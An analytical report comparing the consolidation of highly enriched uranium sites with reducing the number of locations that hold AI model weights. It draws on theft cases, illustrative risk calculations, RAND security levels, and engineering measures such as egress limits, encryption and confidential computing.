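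Y-12 shows that spending money on a site's security does not guarantee its protection. This limits the argument, often made by supporters of consolidation, that a country can protect a few sites better and more cheaply than many. Security at a strong site can also weaken unnoticed, because years may pass before someone tests it. Bunn describes the same pattern across American nuclear security. After a review in 1985, the Department of Energy spent an estimated $1.5 billion on improvements, but within a few years budgets were falling and its security managers were warning of serious gaps. When a country has only a few sites, a lapse at one exposes far more uranium than it would if the material were spread across many.

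Spreading the uranium across more sites would hardly have made it safer, though. The protesters never got inside the storage building, and Y-12 had alarms, even though staff ignored them, while the foreign site that the American team visited had none. The government could also focus its investigation and repairs on one place. Bunn and Harrell call for fewer sites and highly effective security at those that remain, but the United States had reduced the number of sites without securing Y-12 well enough. An AI developer that moves its weights into two data centres would likewise need to test the defences there regularly, preferably by having people try to break in.

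Adding guards only partly protects against insider theft, because guards are insiders too. Bunn and Sagan cite a database of thefts from guarded non-nuclear sites, where guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts.

### Model weights

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Developers have nevertheless lost control of some weights, and people have stolen other AI secrets.

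The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta gave the weights to researchers who applied for access, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. Because Meta had already sent copies to many people outside the company, no one had to break into its data centres.

Mistral, a French developer, had a similar leak in January 2024. Its chief executive confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked a version of one of its models. Both leaks support having fewer sites, since each recipient's computers were another site whose defences the developer did not control. The United States created much the same problem when it exported HEU to research reactors whose security it could not manage. But the leaks only support keeping weights away from outsiders. They don't help much in deciding whether a developer should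 use two of its own data centres or ten.

A case from October 2022 comes closer to theft. NovelAI, a small American company, confirmed that intruders had broken into its code repositories and taken proprietary software. The files that then circulated online included the weights of its image-generating models. These were modified versions of a model that anyone could already download, so the loss was far less serious than the theft of a frontier model would be. But the case shows that intruders can take weights from a company without an authorised recipient's help.

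Other thefts involved information about AI but, as far as anyone has reported, no weights. In July 2024 The New York Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology from an employee forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Such information could help a rival train its own model, but the rival would still have to pay for the training. Distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers, does not require the weights either.

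Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, stole confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs its supercomputers. A jury convicted him in January 2026. According to the indictment, he copied text from the files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. He did this for about a year. Google learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up, and only then searched his past network activity and discovered the full extent of the theft.

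Ding and Smirnov were both trusted employees who took a little at a time in a way that the monitoring did not catch, and both came under suspicion for something other than the theft. Closing other sites would not have directly stopped either man, but it might have helped if it had left fewer people with access or let their employers watch those people more closely.

### Noticing that something is missing

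In principle, the owner of stolen uranium can discover the theft by checking the stock. Checking every known copy of a model's weights would not reveal a theft, because copying leaves the original in place. The developer has to detect the copying itself, from records of who opened the files or of unusually large transfers out of the network, or wait for the stolen model to appear somewhere.

In practice the difference has often been smaller. Owners of stolen HEU usually learned of the loss from the police. Accounts can also show a gap when nobody has stolen anything. The US government's published histories of its stocks listed 2.8 tons of plutonium and 3.2 tons of HEU as unaccounted for. Bunn thinks it very likely that none of this was stolen and that waste and overestimates of production explain the gap, but the old records are too poor to prove it. Hundreds of kilograms of HEU also appeared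 to be missing from a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, in the 1960s. But in that case Bunn thinks senior managers probably stole a large amount and gave it to Israel, though he doubts anyone will ever know for sure.

Uranium still has an advantage once someone suspects a theft, because investigators can measure what is left. Seized uranium can also offer clues to its origin. According to the Center for Public Integrity (2015), police found HEU in identical packaging in Bulgaria in 1999, Paris in 2001 and later Moldova, which suggests a common source. The Russian government has refused to acknowledge that any of its material is missing. The Moldovan smugglers had 4.4 grams and claimed they could supply nine kilograms. If they were telling the truth, the official totals leave out most of the stolen HEU.

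Many uranium thieves were caught because they needed a buyer. The IAEA found that money was the main motive in most cases where the motive was known, and that many of the traffickers were amateurs. Sellers have to approach strangers, some of whom are police. The record therefore probably overrepresents clumsy thieves. A government that stole weights for its own use would not need a buyer, and it could run the model on its own computers for years without giving the developer any reason to suspect a theft.

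Some cases are not public. The IAEA stopped publishing its list of individual HEU and plutonium incidents after 2008, and only participating governments can see the full database. Bunn writes that the US government regards a significant number of further thefts as confirmed but keeps them classified. AI developers also have reasons to keep thefts quiet, since news of one would alarm customers and investors. OpenAI told its employees about the 2023 intrusion within months, but the public learned of it from a newspaper more than a year later.

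The lack of a confirmed theft of frontier weights is weak evidence that they are safe, even if nobody is hiding one. Few companies make frontier models, and the models have been valuable enough to attract spies for only a few years. If five developers each faced an independent 5 percent chance of theft every year, there would still be a 46 percent chance of no thefts in three years.

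## Risk calculations: what closing a site achieves

Theft records are too sparse to show how much closing one site reduces the danger, so analysts have to calculate it from assumptions about how thieves behave and how well each site would resist them. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, some of which suit uranium but not model weights.

### Sites and tons

Bunn and Harrell count sites rather than tons because even one terrorist bomb would be a catastrophe, so a store of 1,000 nuclear weapons poses nearly the same risk of theft as a store of ten. Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) point out in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* that an extra site, by contrast, adds another group of insiders with access and another chance of a mistake in the defences. They therefore measure progress by the share of sites cleared, which they consider a much better guide than the number of kilograms removed.

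Quantity still matters at a site with less than a bomb's worth of material. *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn 2006) notes that it can also matter at a plant that processes a lot of material every year, where insiders can more easily take a little at a time.

Bunn and Harrell's case for fewer sites contains two claims with different implications for closing a well-guarded site. They describe every site as another chance for theft, which implies that closing any site helps. They also expect terrorists to take material from wherever it is easiest to get, which implies that closing a well-guarded site does very little, since the terrorists would have gone somewhere else anyway.

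### If every site is a separate risk

Call the chance of a theft at a site in a given year p. The chance that the site gets through the year without one is 1 − p. If events at one site have no bearing on the others, the chance that all of them get through is the product of these figures. The chance of at least one theft is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ), or 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) for short.

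An owner with 25 sites might have 20 strong ones, each with a 0.2 percent chance of theft per year, and five weak ones, each with a 3 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for uranium or weights. The chance that all the strong sites go a year without a theft is 0.998 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 96.1 percent. For the weak sites it is 85.9 percent. Multiplying the two gives 82.5 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is 17.5 percent.

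Closing the five weak sites cuts the risk to 3.9 percent, while closing 15 of the strong ones cuts it only to 15.0 percent. Closing just one weak site cuts it slightly more, to 14.9 percent. The share of sites cleared is therefore a poor measure of risk reduction when sites differ this much. Bunn and colleagues partly allow for this by suggesting that officials could also count sites within a particular category of concern.

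The owner could also keep the weak sites open and upgrade their defences to match the others. That gives 25 strong sites and a risk of 4.9 percent, not much higher than the risk after closing the weak ones. Most of the benefit comes from eliminating weak defences, whether by upgrading the sites or closing them. The main advantage of closure is that it lasts, because an empty building needs no guards and its security can't decay.

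### A model built on attempts

The formula assumes that each site has its own fixed risk, which is questionable because it implies that adding a site also adds thieves. Bunn rejected this assumption, which he found in a 1997 dissertation by Roger Avedon, as well as a 1984 analysis by Edwin Zebrowski that made the risk proportional to the quantity of material. He thought it more realistic to start from the terrorists, because only a few groups want a nuclear bomb and have any chance of getting one, and each makes only a few attempts.

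His model first multiplies the number of such groups by the yearly chance that each makes a serious attempt. This gives A, the expected number of attempts a year. An attempt can follow one of four routes, and for each route the model multiplies the chance that a group chooses it by the chance that it works. Bunn offered these values as one plausible example:

| Route | Chance that a group chooses it | Chance that it works | Product |
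|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Theft by insiders | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Purchase on the black market | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| Supply by a government | 20% | 5% | 1% |

The products add up to 20 percent, the chance that an attempt yields a weapon or the material for one. The group then has a 40 percent chance of turning what it obtained into a working bomb and a 70 percent chance of delivering and detonating it. An attempt therefore has a 5.6 percent chance, P, of ending in a nuclear attack. If two groups each have a 30 percent chance of trying in a given year, the average number of attempts per year, A, is 0.6. The risk of an attack is 1 − (1 − P)^A, or 3.4 percent, per year and 29 percent over ten years. Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, so the expected loss is about $1.17 trillion a decade.

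The number of sites is not a variable in this model and matters only through its effect on the chances that a theft succeeds. Those chances depend mostly on the sites with the weakest security, because thieves are more likely to choose them and to succeed there. Bunn expected security levels to cluster by country, since each country writes its own rules. A theft is likely only where thieves are able to defeat security at the low end of the range. He concluded that improving security at a few of the most vulnerable sites, or removing their material, could reduce the risk a lot for a modest cost.

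He modelled a security programme that halves the chance of success for both kinds of theft and makes black-market purchases 40 percent less likely to work. He also assumed that the poorer prospects would deter a fifth of the attempts. The ten-year risk then falls from 29 to 14 percent. A counterterrorism policy that eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed is almost as effective, cutting the risk to about 15 percent. The original calculation gives 9.4 percent because it mistakenly uses the yearly risk, 3.4 percent, instead of the risk per attempt, 5.6 percent.

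### Can anyone know the inputs?

*Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* (Downes and Hobbs, 2017) reports expert estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear terrorism that range from one in three billion to more than one in two. The upper figure comes from the political scientist Graham Allison, but Bunn cites him among people who gave estimates for a whole decade. If Allison's figure does cover a decade, converting it to a yearly chance would narrow the range only slightly.

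Downes and Hobbs doubt that any such number means much. Insurers can calculate the risk of a car crash from a long record of crashes, but no terrorist has ever set off a nuclear bomb. Bunn's estimates for the black market rest on the experience of two groups, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, neither of which obtained any nuclear material.

Their other main objection is that Bunn's model takes a group's choice between theft and purchase as an input. A group presumably chooses whichever it judges more likely to work, so the model should calculate that choice. Attackers also change their plans when defences change. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorists took more hostages and attempted more assassinations, and a similar number of people died. Bunn acknowledged that adversaries adapt, but his equations do not model this. He had to adjust the inputs by hand, as he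 did when he assumed that a fifth of the attempts would stop.

These objections are a good reason not to treat 29 percent as a measurement. They matter less when the model is used to compare policies, and Downes and Hobbs themselves think models can help people structure their thinking and see where they disagree. Much of the disagreement about closing sites is over how attackers choose their targets.

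### When the attacker chooses

In a different calculation for the same 25 sites, an attack now has a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding at a strong site and a 3 percent chance at a weak one, and one attacker makes one attempt a year. If the attacker can tell which sites are weak, the yearly risk is 3 percent. Closing all 20 strong sites would not change it, and neither would closing four of the weak ones, because the attacker would go to the fifth. The risk falls to 0.2 percent only when the last weak site closes.

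An attacker who cannot tell the sites apart and picks one at random has a 0.76 percent chance of success. Closing 15 strong sites raises that chance to 1.6 percent, because half of the remaining ten sites are weak. A programme that starts with the sites that are easiest to close could have the same effect if the cooperative owners are also the careful ones.

Real attackers probably know something about their targets but not everything. Bunn notes that outsiders find it hard to observe the measures a site takes against its own staff. It is reasonable to assume only one or two attempts to steal uranium, since a group that fails at a reactor may lose its people and will put every other site on alert. Hackers who want model weights can often try again easily, from another country and without anyone noticing the first attempt. An attacker who tries all 25 sites in a year has a 17.5 percent chance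 of succeeding at least once, the same result as the formula for independent sites gives. That formula may therefore fit weights better than it fits uranium, and if so, closing even a strong site has some value.

Another reason to close sites that look strong is that their owners may be wrong about them. Y-12 looked strong until three protesters reached its storage building. Bunn argues that each additional facility increases the chance that at least one has security poor enough for terrorists to defeat. If each site has an independent 5 percent chance of a serious flaw that its owner does not know about, the chance that at least one site has such a flaw is 72 percent with 25 sites and 23 percent with five. Closing 20 of the 25 sites, even at random, would therefore make a skilled attacker who searches for a flaw much less likely to find one.

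### Shared weaknesses

In practice, one mistake can expose several sites at once, whereas the calculations so far are for sites that fail independently. Uranium stores in one country may follow the same inadequate rules, as the clustering in Bunn's model implies. A developer's data centres could have much more in common, such as their software, administrators and system for checking passwords.

A flaw shared by all sites adds one more term to the formula. If the chance that someone exploits it in a given year is c, and doing so gives access to every site, the yearly risk becomes 1 − (1 − c)∏(1 − pᵢ). With c at 2 percent, the risk from the 25 sites is 19.1 percent. Closing the weak sites lowers it to 5.8 percent. About a third of that comes from the shared flaw, and closing more sites would not reduce that part unless every site closed.

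| Assumption about theft | All 25 sites | After closing the 5 weak | After closing 15 strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risk at every site | 17.5% | 3.9% | 15.0% |
| One attack a year, on the weakest site | 3.0% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| One attack a year, on a random site | 0.8% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| Independent risks plus a 2% common flaw | 19.1% | 5.8% | 16.7% |

Closing the weak sites reduces the risk in every row, while closing strong ones reduces it slightly, leaves it unchanged or increases it. The rows assume different numbers of attacks, so their risks are not comparable.

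Since a site means one set of administrators and defences, ten data centres that share administrators are closer to one site than to ten. A developer that moves all its copies of the weights into two of them removes some of the physical risk from burglars or dishonest technicians, but may do little about hackers. Giving each data centre separate administrators and passwords would limit the damage from a stolen account, but a thief needs only one full copy, and there would be more accounts to steal.

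Even the managers of heavily guarded nuclear sites have struggled with such connections. The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems for the DOE Nuclear Weapons* (2011) identified the interactions and dependencies among security measures as one of three key shortcomings in how the United States protects its nuclear weapons complex.

### Moving and concentrating

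Clearing a site of uranium usually requires transporting the material, which temporarily adds risk. Bunn and Harrell argue that total risk over the years still falls, provided that both the transport and the destination are secure.

The time it takes to offset the risk of moving the material depends on how risky the site was. If a shipment has a 1 percent chance of theft, emptying a site with a yearly theft risk of 3 percent offsets that in about four months, while emptying one with a yearly risk of 0.2 percent takes five years. These periods are a little too short because they ignore any risk the material adds at its destination. However, converting a reactor that regularly needs fresh HEU also ends future deliveries and their risk of theft. Where material must travel, Bunn and Harrell favour loads below the Category I threshold, so that a single robbery yields less.

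Weights have an advantage over uranium when a site closes, since a developer can delete them on site instead of shipping them elsewhere, though it must first find every backup. Developers also send each new version of a model to every site that runs it, so fewer sites means fewer transfers that could go wrong.

Concentration may lead attackers to put more effort into the remaining sites. Suppose the owner has already closed the five weak sites and now cuts the strong ones from 20 to five. If each remaining site faces the same number of attacks as before, the yearly risk falls from 3.9 to 1.0 percent. If the attackers redirect all their attacks to the remaining sites, each faces four times as many and the yearly risk stays at 3.9 percent.

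Bunn answers that an owner with fewer facilities can defend each one better for less money. If better defences halved the chance that an attack succeeds, the risk from the five sites would fall to 2.0 percent, even if attackers redirected all their efforts at them. In that case, the reduction comes from the extra protection, so an owner who keeps the savings instead of spending them on protection gets none of it. The attackers may also respond to better defences by recruiting more people and improving their methods, and Bunn admits that nobody knows how far they could go.

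Adding copies of the same model to a data centre that already holds it gives a thief nothing extra. Putting several different models in one data centre makes that site a better target, because a thief could steal them all in a single break-in. Consolidation therefore looks safer when it reduces the number of sites that hold each model than when it gathers every model in one place.

### One theft or several

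The calculations so far treat any theft as a disaster. For uranium this is often too pessimistic, since a thief gets a limited amount and may need to rob more than one site. Suppose each of the 25 sites holds only half the uranium a bomb requires, and the same group must rob two of them within a year to get enough. The chance of at least two thefts at different sites is 1.4 percent, compared with 17.5 percent for at least one theft. Closing the five weak sites reduces the 1.4 percent to 0.07 percent.

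Closing the weak sites makes thieves about 19 times less likely to get enough uranium for a bomb if they need two thefts, but only about four and a half times less likely if one theft is enough. Model weights are always the one-theft case, because one complete copy gives the thief everything. A group could spread its uranium thefts over several years, which would make the difference smaller but also leave more time for it to be caught.

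Defenders also have a chance to stop an attack after uranium is stolen. In Bunn's example, only 28 percent of the groups that obtain a weapon or material go on to detonate a bomb, because they still have to build and deliver it. A stolen AI model already works, though the thief needs computers and some skill to run it.

The size of the possible loss also differs. A second theft of uranium could mean a second bomb, so closing a site reduces both the chance of theft and the total harm possible. A second theft of the same weights by the same thief adds almost no harm, since the thief could have duplicated the first copy. Closing sites makes a model less likely to be stolen, but if it is stolen anyway, the loss is as large as it would have been with 25 sites. The loss can grow if the thief passes the weights to others.

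### How long the protection is worth having

HEU stays usable for a bomb indefinitely, so the benefit of removing it keeps growing. If the invented figures for independent sites held for ten years, the chance of at least one theft during that time would be 85 percent with all 25 sites and 33 percent without the weak ones. Removing HEU could therefore be well worth the effort even if it took several years to negotiate.

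A model's weights lose much of their value to a thief once anyone can download an equally capable model. Suppose this happens four months after release. If the yearly risk of theft is 17.5 percent, the chance of no theft is 82.5 percent over a year and the cube root of that, 93.8 percent, over four months. The four-month risk is therefore 6.2 percent, or 1.3 percent if the developer has closed the weak sites. Closing them avoids about 4.9 percentage points of risk, compared with 13.6 over a full year.

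Delay removes much of this benefit. If the developer needs three of the four months to clear the weak sites, only one month of protection remains, and the avoided risk drops to about 1.3 points. Even 4.9 points is an overestimate of what a thief would lose in practice, because a theft is as likely late in the period as early in it, so on average the thief would have only about two months before everyone else caught up.

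But developers keep releasing new models. If the same data centres receive a new one every four months, the chance that thieves steal at least one of the year's three models while it is still ahead of public models is again 17.5 percent, or 3.9 percent without the weak sites. Deleting an ageing model from a site achieves little, but permanently ceasing to send new models there reduces the risk as much in this calculation as closing a uranium store does in its first year. Unlike the uranium store, the site can go back into use whenever the developer changes its mind.

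### Numbers that someone would have to measure

These percentages are hypothetical. To replace them with real ones, an owner would need to know at least how often serious attackers try, how likely they are to succeed at each site, how many sites a single failure would expose, and how well attackers can tell a weak site from a strong one. For weights, the owner would also need to know how soon an equivalent model will be public.

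A few years without a theft would not be enough to estimate these numbers. The imaginary owner has a 56 percent chance of going three years without a theft if the weak sites stay open, and an 89 percent chance if they are closed.

Congress asked the National Research Council whether formal risk calculations could improve security at American nuclear weapons sites. The Council advised against designing the defences around such calculations, because there was no comprehensive analytical basis for predicting how an adversary would attack or how likely each method was to work. It did recommend some related techniques, including systematic analysis of the security system and a wider, more inventive range of attack scenarios. More than a decade later, analysts of nuclear terrorism still faced significant uncertainty because they lacked direct evidence, according to the National Academies' *Risk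 Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023).

Some of the inputs are easier to estimate than others. An owner can hire people to attack each site and see where they get in, which gives a rough ranking of the sites but not a yearly probability of a breach. It can also list the accounts and software that would open more than one site. The number of serious attempts is much harder to estimate, because the owner knows only about the ones it detects and is most likely to miss the most capable attackers.

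## Engineering evidence: where copies of weights are and which can go

Before a developer closes a site, it needs to know what the copies of the weights there are for. Some are constantly used to serve customers, some are left over from training or research, and some are on networks that the developer's staff are not allowed to access. RAND sorted the places where weights need protection into five environments: training, research, the developer's internal use, service to the public over a network, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model.

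### From training to customers

Training a frontier model uses thousands of linked accelerators, the chips that do most of the calculation in AI. Some of them fail during a run that lasts weeks or months, so the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the weights from which training can restart. A checkpoint from late in the run is almost as useful to a thief as the finished model. Checkpoints are also the easiest copies to give up, because the developer needs few of them once the run is complete, though researchers may want to keep some to study how the model's abilities developed.

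Researchers inside the company receive the finished model to test and try to improve it, but most of them don't need their own copy. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that most work in the laboratories would not require direct access to the full model's weights. A researcher who only needs the model's answers can send requests to a shared copy, as a customer does. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from a non-profit task force that works with AI companies and security specialists, identifies exceptions that include further training and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings).

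To serve customers, the developer loads the weights onto servers in several data centres, some owned by other companies. Amazon and Google, for example, both sell cloud access to Claude, the model family of the American developer Anthropic. Each cloud company has its own administrators and defences, so each adds at least one site, even if its data centre is next door to one the developer already uses.

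Some customers want the model in their own building. In 2025 Google began to offer its Gemini models on servers in customers' data centres, including those with no internet connection. This arrangement most closely resembles the export of HEU to foreign research reactors, and it carries the same risk that led to the LLaMA and Mistral leaks.

### Copies on government networks

The best-documented transfer to a government site was at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to deploy one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer there, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. Los Alamos National Laboratory said it planned to install the models and then move the machine to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August 2025 Venado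 had moved and was running OpenAI's o3. The announcement does not mention weights, but a model cannot run without them, and a computer on a classified network cannot send queries to OpenAI's commercial servers. A usable copy of the weights must therefore be inside the government's network.

Venado serves researchers from the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories. If each laboratory had installed the model on its own machine, the government would have added three sites instead of one. Classified networks need local weights, so sharing a machine is probably the most practical way to limit copies on them.

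More classified networks are getting frontier models. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to bring frontier AI to its classified networks (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The eight include OpenAI, which trains models, and Oracle and Amazon Web Services, which rent out computers. Oracle alone has ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers. It is unclear from the agreements how many copies will exist, but a developer whose model runs in several companies' classified clouds has to rely on several sets of administrators it did not choose.

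The Pentagon has also discussed training models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The training would take place in an accredited data centre, on a copy of a company's model, and the company's staff could see the data only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The resulting weights would contain sensitive intelligence, so they could hardly go back to the developer's ordinary servers, and the site would be difficult to merge with any other.

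Partnerships of this kind give attackers more ways in. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* warns that attackers may enter through any new institution or cloud connection, and may target a weaker partner when the laboratory is too hard to breach. CSIS is mainly concerned with plans to share scientific data, but the same reasoning applies to weights.

### How 100,000 accelerators can hold 12,500 copies at a few sites

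A model with a trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up about 1 terabyte if each parameter is stored in one byte. A server with eight accelerators, each with 180 gigabytes of memory, has 1.44 terabytes in total, which is enough for one copy of the model and the text it is working on. A developer that runs this model on 100,000 accelerators in such servers has 12,500 copies.

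The number of copies depends on engineering choices that have little to do with theft. If the developer stores each parameter in half a byte, which may make the model slightly less accurate, the weights fit on four accelerators and the same machines can hold 25,000 copies. If it spreads each copy over a rack of 72 linked accelerators, which can serve more users at once, the machines can hold only about 1,390. Each accelerator in the rack then holds about 14 gigabytes of the weights, compared with 125 gigabytes in the eight-accelerator server. Spreading the weights this way would protect the model from someone who steals a single accelerator, but an intruder who controls the rack can still collect all the pieces.

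The 12,500 copies could all be in one very large data centre, or in four data centres under one team of administrators. If instead 96,000 of the accelerators were in four large data centres and the other 4,000 were in 20 small ones, each with its own administrators, the small data centres would hold 500 copies. Closing them would remove 20 of the 24 sites but only 4 percent of the copies and computing capacity. Small deployments for particular regions or customers are therefore the obvious candidates for closure, especially if their defences are also weaker.

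Copies in storage are easy to overlook when counting. A data centre normally keeps a stored copy of the weights, as well as those in its accelerators, because servers need to reload them after a restart. Backups add more copies. A storage system can hold the complete weights, and so be a target for theft, even if it has no accelerators.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study defined five security levels by the attackers a system could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

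| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls, encryption where practical |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage on dedicated machines, restricted software for all access |
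| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

As early as SL2, RAND called it critical to centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. Centralising them matters because a security team can't monitor or restrict copies it doesn't know about. RAND also warned that even when security is otherwise comprehensive, thieves can take the weights from a less secure copy.

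The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on the lower security levels but not on the higher ones. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others considered such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND suggested that restricted software could ease the disagreement by letting people use the weights without being able to copy them. Consolidating sites does not by itself reduce the number of people with access, since merging two sites with 30 authorised people each can produce one site with 60.

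RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024. Its later, less ambitious guidance, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, tells organisations to encrypt weights, restrict access by role and keep weights off local devices. It also recommends a central inventory of the models in production, which would help with counting sites but might miss checkpoints and research copies. It advises backing up weights regularly in secure locations, which adds copies, but a developer with one copy and no backup could lose the whole product of a training run in a fire.

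*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank what the field should do next. Hardware that protects weights and other secrets while a model is running came fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof module for storing and using weights came eighth. None of the ten highest-ranked areas is about keeping weights in fewer places. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers. They disclose that several recommendations could bring it business, but do not name the two hardware projects among them.

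### Limits on outgoing data

The SL5 Task Force has gone furthest in turning RAND's top security level, SL5, into a design. It wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, with defences against attackers who have the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion. A draft by Thiergart and colleagues would keep the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated groups of computers that each occupy a single facility. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop anyone from sending the weights out through the network, even if other defences failed. The draft restricts what can leave each enclave, but it allows several enclaves in different places and doesn't fix their number.

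These enclaves are for development and internal use on a network with no outside connections, but a rough calculation shows how much a limit on outgoing data could slow theft from a server that answers the public. A server that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs to send out only 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, stealing 1 terabyte of weights would take about 290 days, by which time the model might no longer be worth stealing. A data centre with 1,000 such servers needs a limit 1,000 times higher, so an intruder using its full capacity could steal the weights in seven hours, though customers would notice that their answers had stopped. An intruder who hid the theft in 1 percent of the traffic would need about 29 days.

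Concentrating servers therefore makes a single limit on the whole site less effective. A developer that consolidates would do better to limit each server or small group of servers separately and watch for intruders who combine them. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others expected them to be ineffective and to severely harm legitimate use.

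### Encryption and protected chips

Encryption at rest means that the developer stores the weights in scrambled form and keeps the key somewhere else, so a thief who steals only the disk gets nothing usable. This makes backups much less dangerous, since a developer could keep encrypted copies in ten places and the keys in one or two. However, the key then becomes worth stealing, and no practical limit on outgoing data would stop it from being sent out, because a typical key is only 32 bytes long.

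An ordinary server also has to decrypt the weights before it can use them, which can expose them to the people who run it. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected area of the hardware. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a statement of its identity and the software it is running. The developer's key service checks the statement and sends the decryption key only if both are acceptable. The weights then enter the chip encrypted, and the server's operators cannot read them.

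If this worked perfectly, a cloud company's administrators could no longer steal the weights from its data centre. A developer could keep using the building and still get much of the benefit of closing it. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported the technology as a next step, but in 2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production.

Important gaps remain. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection on Blackwell, a generation of accelerators from the chipmaker Nvidia, depends partly on a protected area in the server's main processor. Manufacturers also do not claim that the commercial products resist physical attacks, which a dishonest technician or a hostile host government could attempt. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal. New security features take years to build into chips, so developers that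 want them by 2028 need to persuade manufacturers well in advance.

A developer can tie a copy of the weights to particular chips by encrypting it so that only those chips can obtain the key. An intruder who stole the file could not run it on other machines without the key, but could still misuse the model on the chips where it is installed or try to extract a chip's secret key. RAND recommended research into similar devices, modelled on the tamper-resistant boxes that banks use for encryption keys.

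### What could replace a local copy

Reactor conversion removed the dangerous material and left the reactor running, usually with slightly fewer neutrons. Hosted access similarly lets a customer who has been running a model locally give up the weights and keep using the model. The customer sends requests over a network to the full model, while the weights stay with the developer or its cloud provider. The customer gets the same capability and no longer has to buy and maintain the servers.

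The customer can no longer work offline or keep sensitive questions on site. The developer can also change or withdraw the model, and the customer cannot examine or alter the weights. These limits may be acceptable to an office that drafts reports, but a submarine crew or a classified laboratory cannot accept them. For such users, a shared government site like Venado is the nearest equivalent.

A rival can also use a hosted model's answers to train its own model (distillation), and AI Frontiers reports that researchers have extracted parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. Nevo said that nobody has a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers cannot extract its weights. Closing a customer's local site therefore removes one route to the weights but increases the use of another, hosted access, although stealing a complete model through queries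 is much harder than copying a file.

The other substitute is to keep the local servers but run a weaker model on them. The customer keeps offline use and local control but loses performance on difficult tasks. If the weaker model is no better than models anyone can download, its theft adds almost no danger, so this option resembles LEU more closely than hosted access does. But a customer with a weaker model may fall further behind each time the developer improves the full one, whereas a research reactor that converts to LEU loses a little performance only once. A weaker model works best for routine jobs, such as sorting documents or transcribing speech, where the customer would not notice the difference.

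Weights tied to chips are meant to avoid both sacrifices. The customer keeps the full model and can run it offline, while a stolen file has little value. In that respect they would be even better than LEU fuel. But LEU's protection is physical, while locked weights still contain everything a thief wants, and one successful attack on the lock would release it. Until outside experts have tested such chips for years, a developer would be unwise to treat the sites that use them as closed.

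### The price of using fewer data centres

Users far from a data centre wait longer, but for ordinary questions the difference is small. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a message to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away and back takes at least a tenth of a second. An answer that takes ten seconds to write would arrive about 1 percent later. The delay matters more in spoken conversation, because people notice short pauses. It also matters more for an AI agent whose tools run far from the model, since 200 exchanges in a row would add 20 seconds.

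Outages are a more expensive problem. Suppose customers need 90,000 accelerators at peak, and the developer wants to be able to meet that demand after losing any one data centre. With ten equal data centres it needs 100,000 accelerators in total, with three it needs 135,000, and with two it needs 180,000, because the remaining sites must be able to carry the full load. The developer could recover much of the cost by using the spare machines for training and interrupting that work in an emergency. It could also accept slower service after a failure. Even so, moving from ten data centres to two is much harder than closing 20 small ones that provide 4 percent of the capacity.

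Very large data centres also need a great deal of electricity, and a developer may be using several locations simply because no single one could supply enough. Training can also need more power than one location can supply, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their single-facility rule might make training across distant data centres impossible. They doubt whether even several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link against the most capable states, so they require encrypted disks for large transfers between enclaves.

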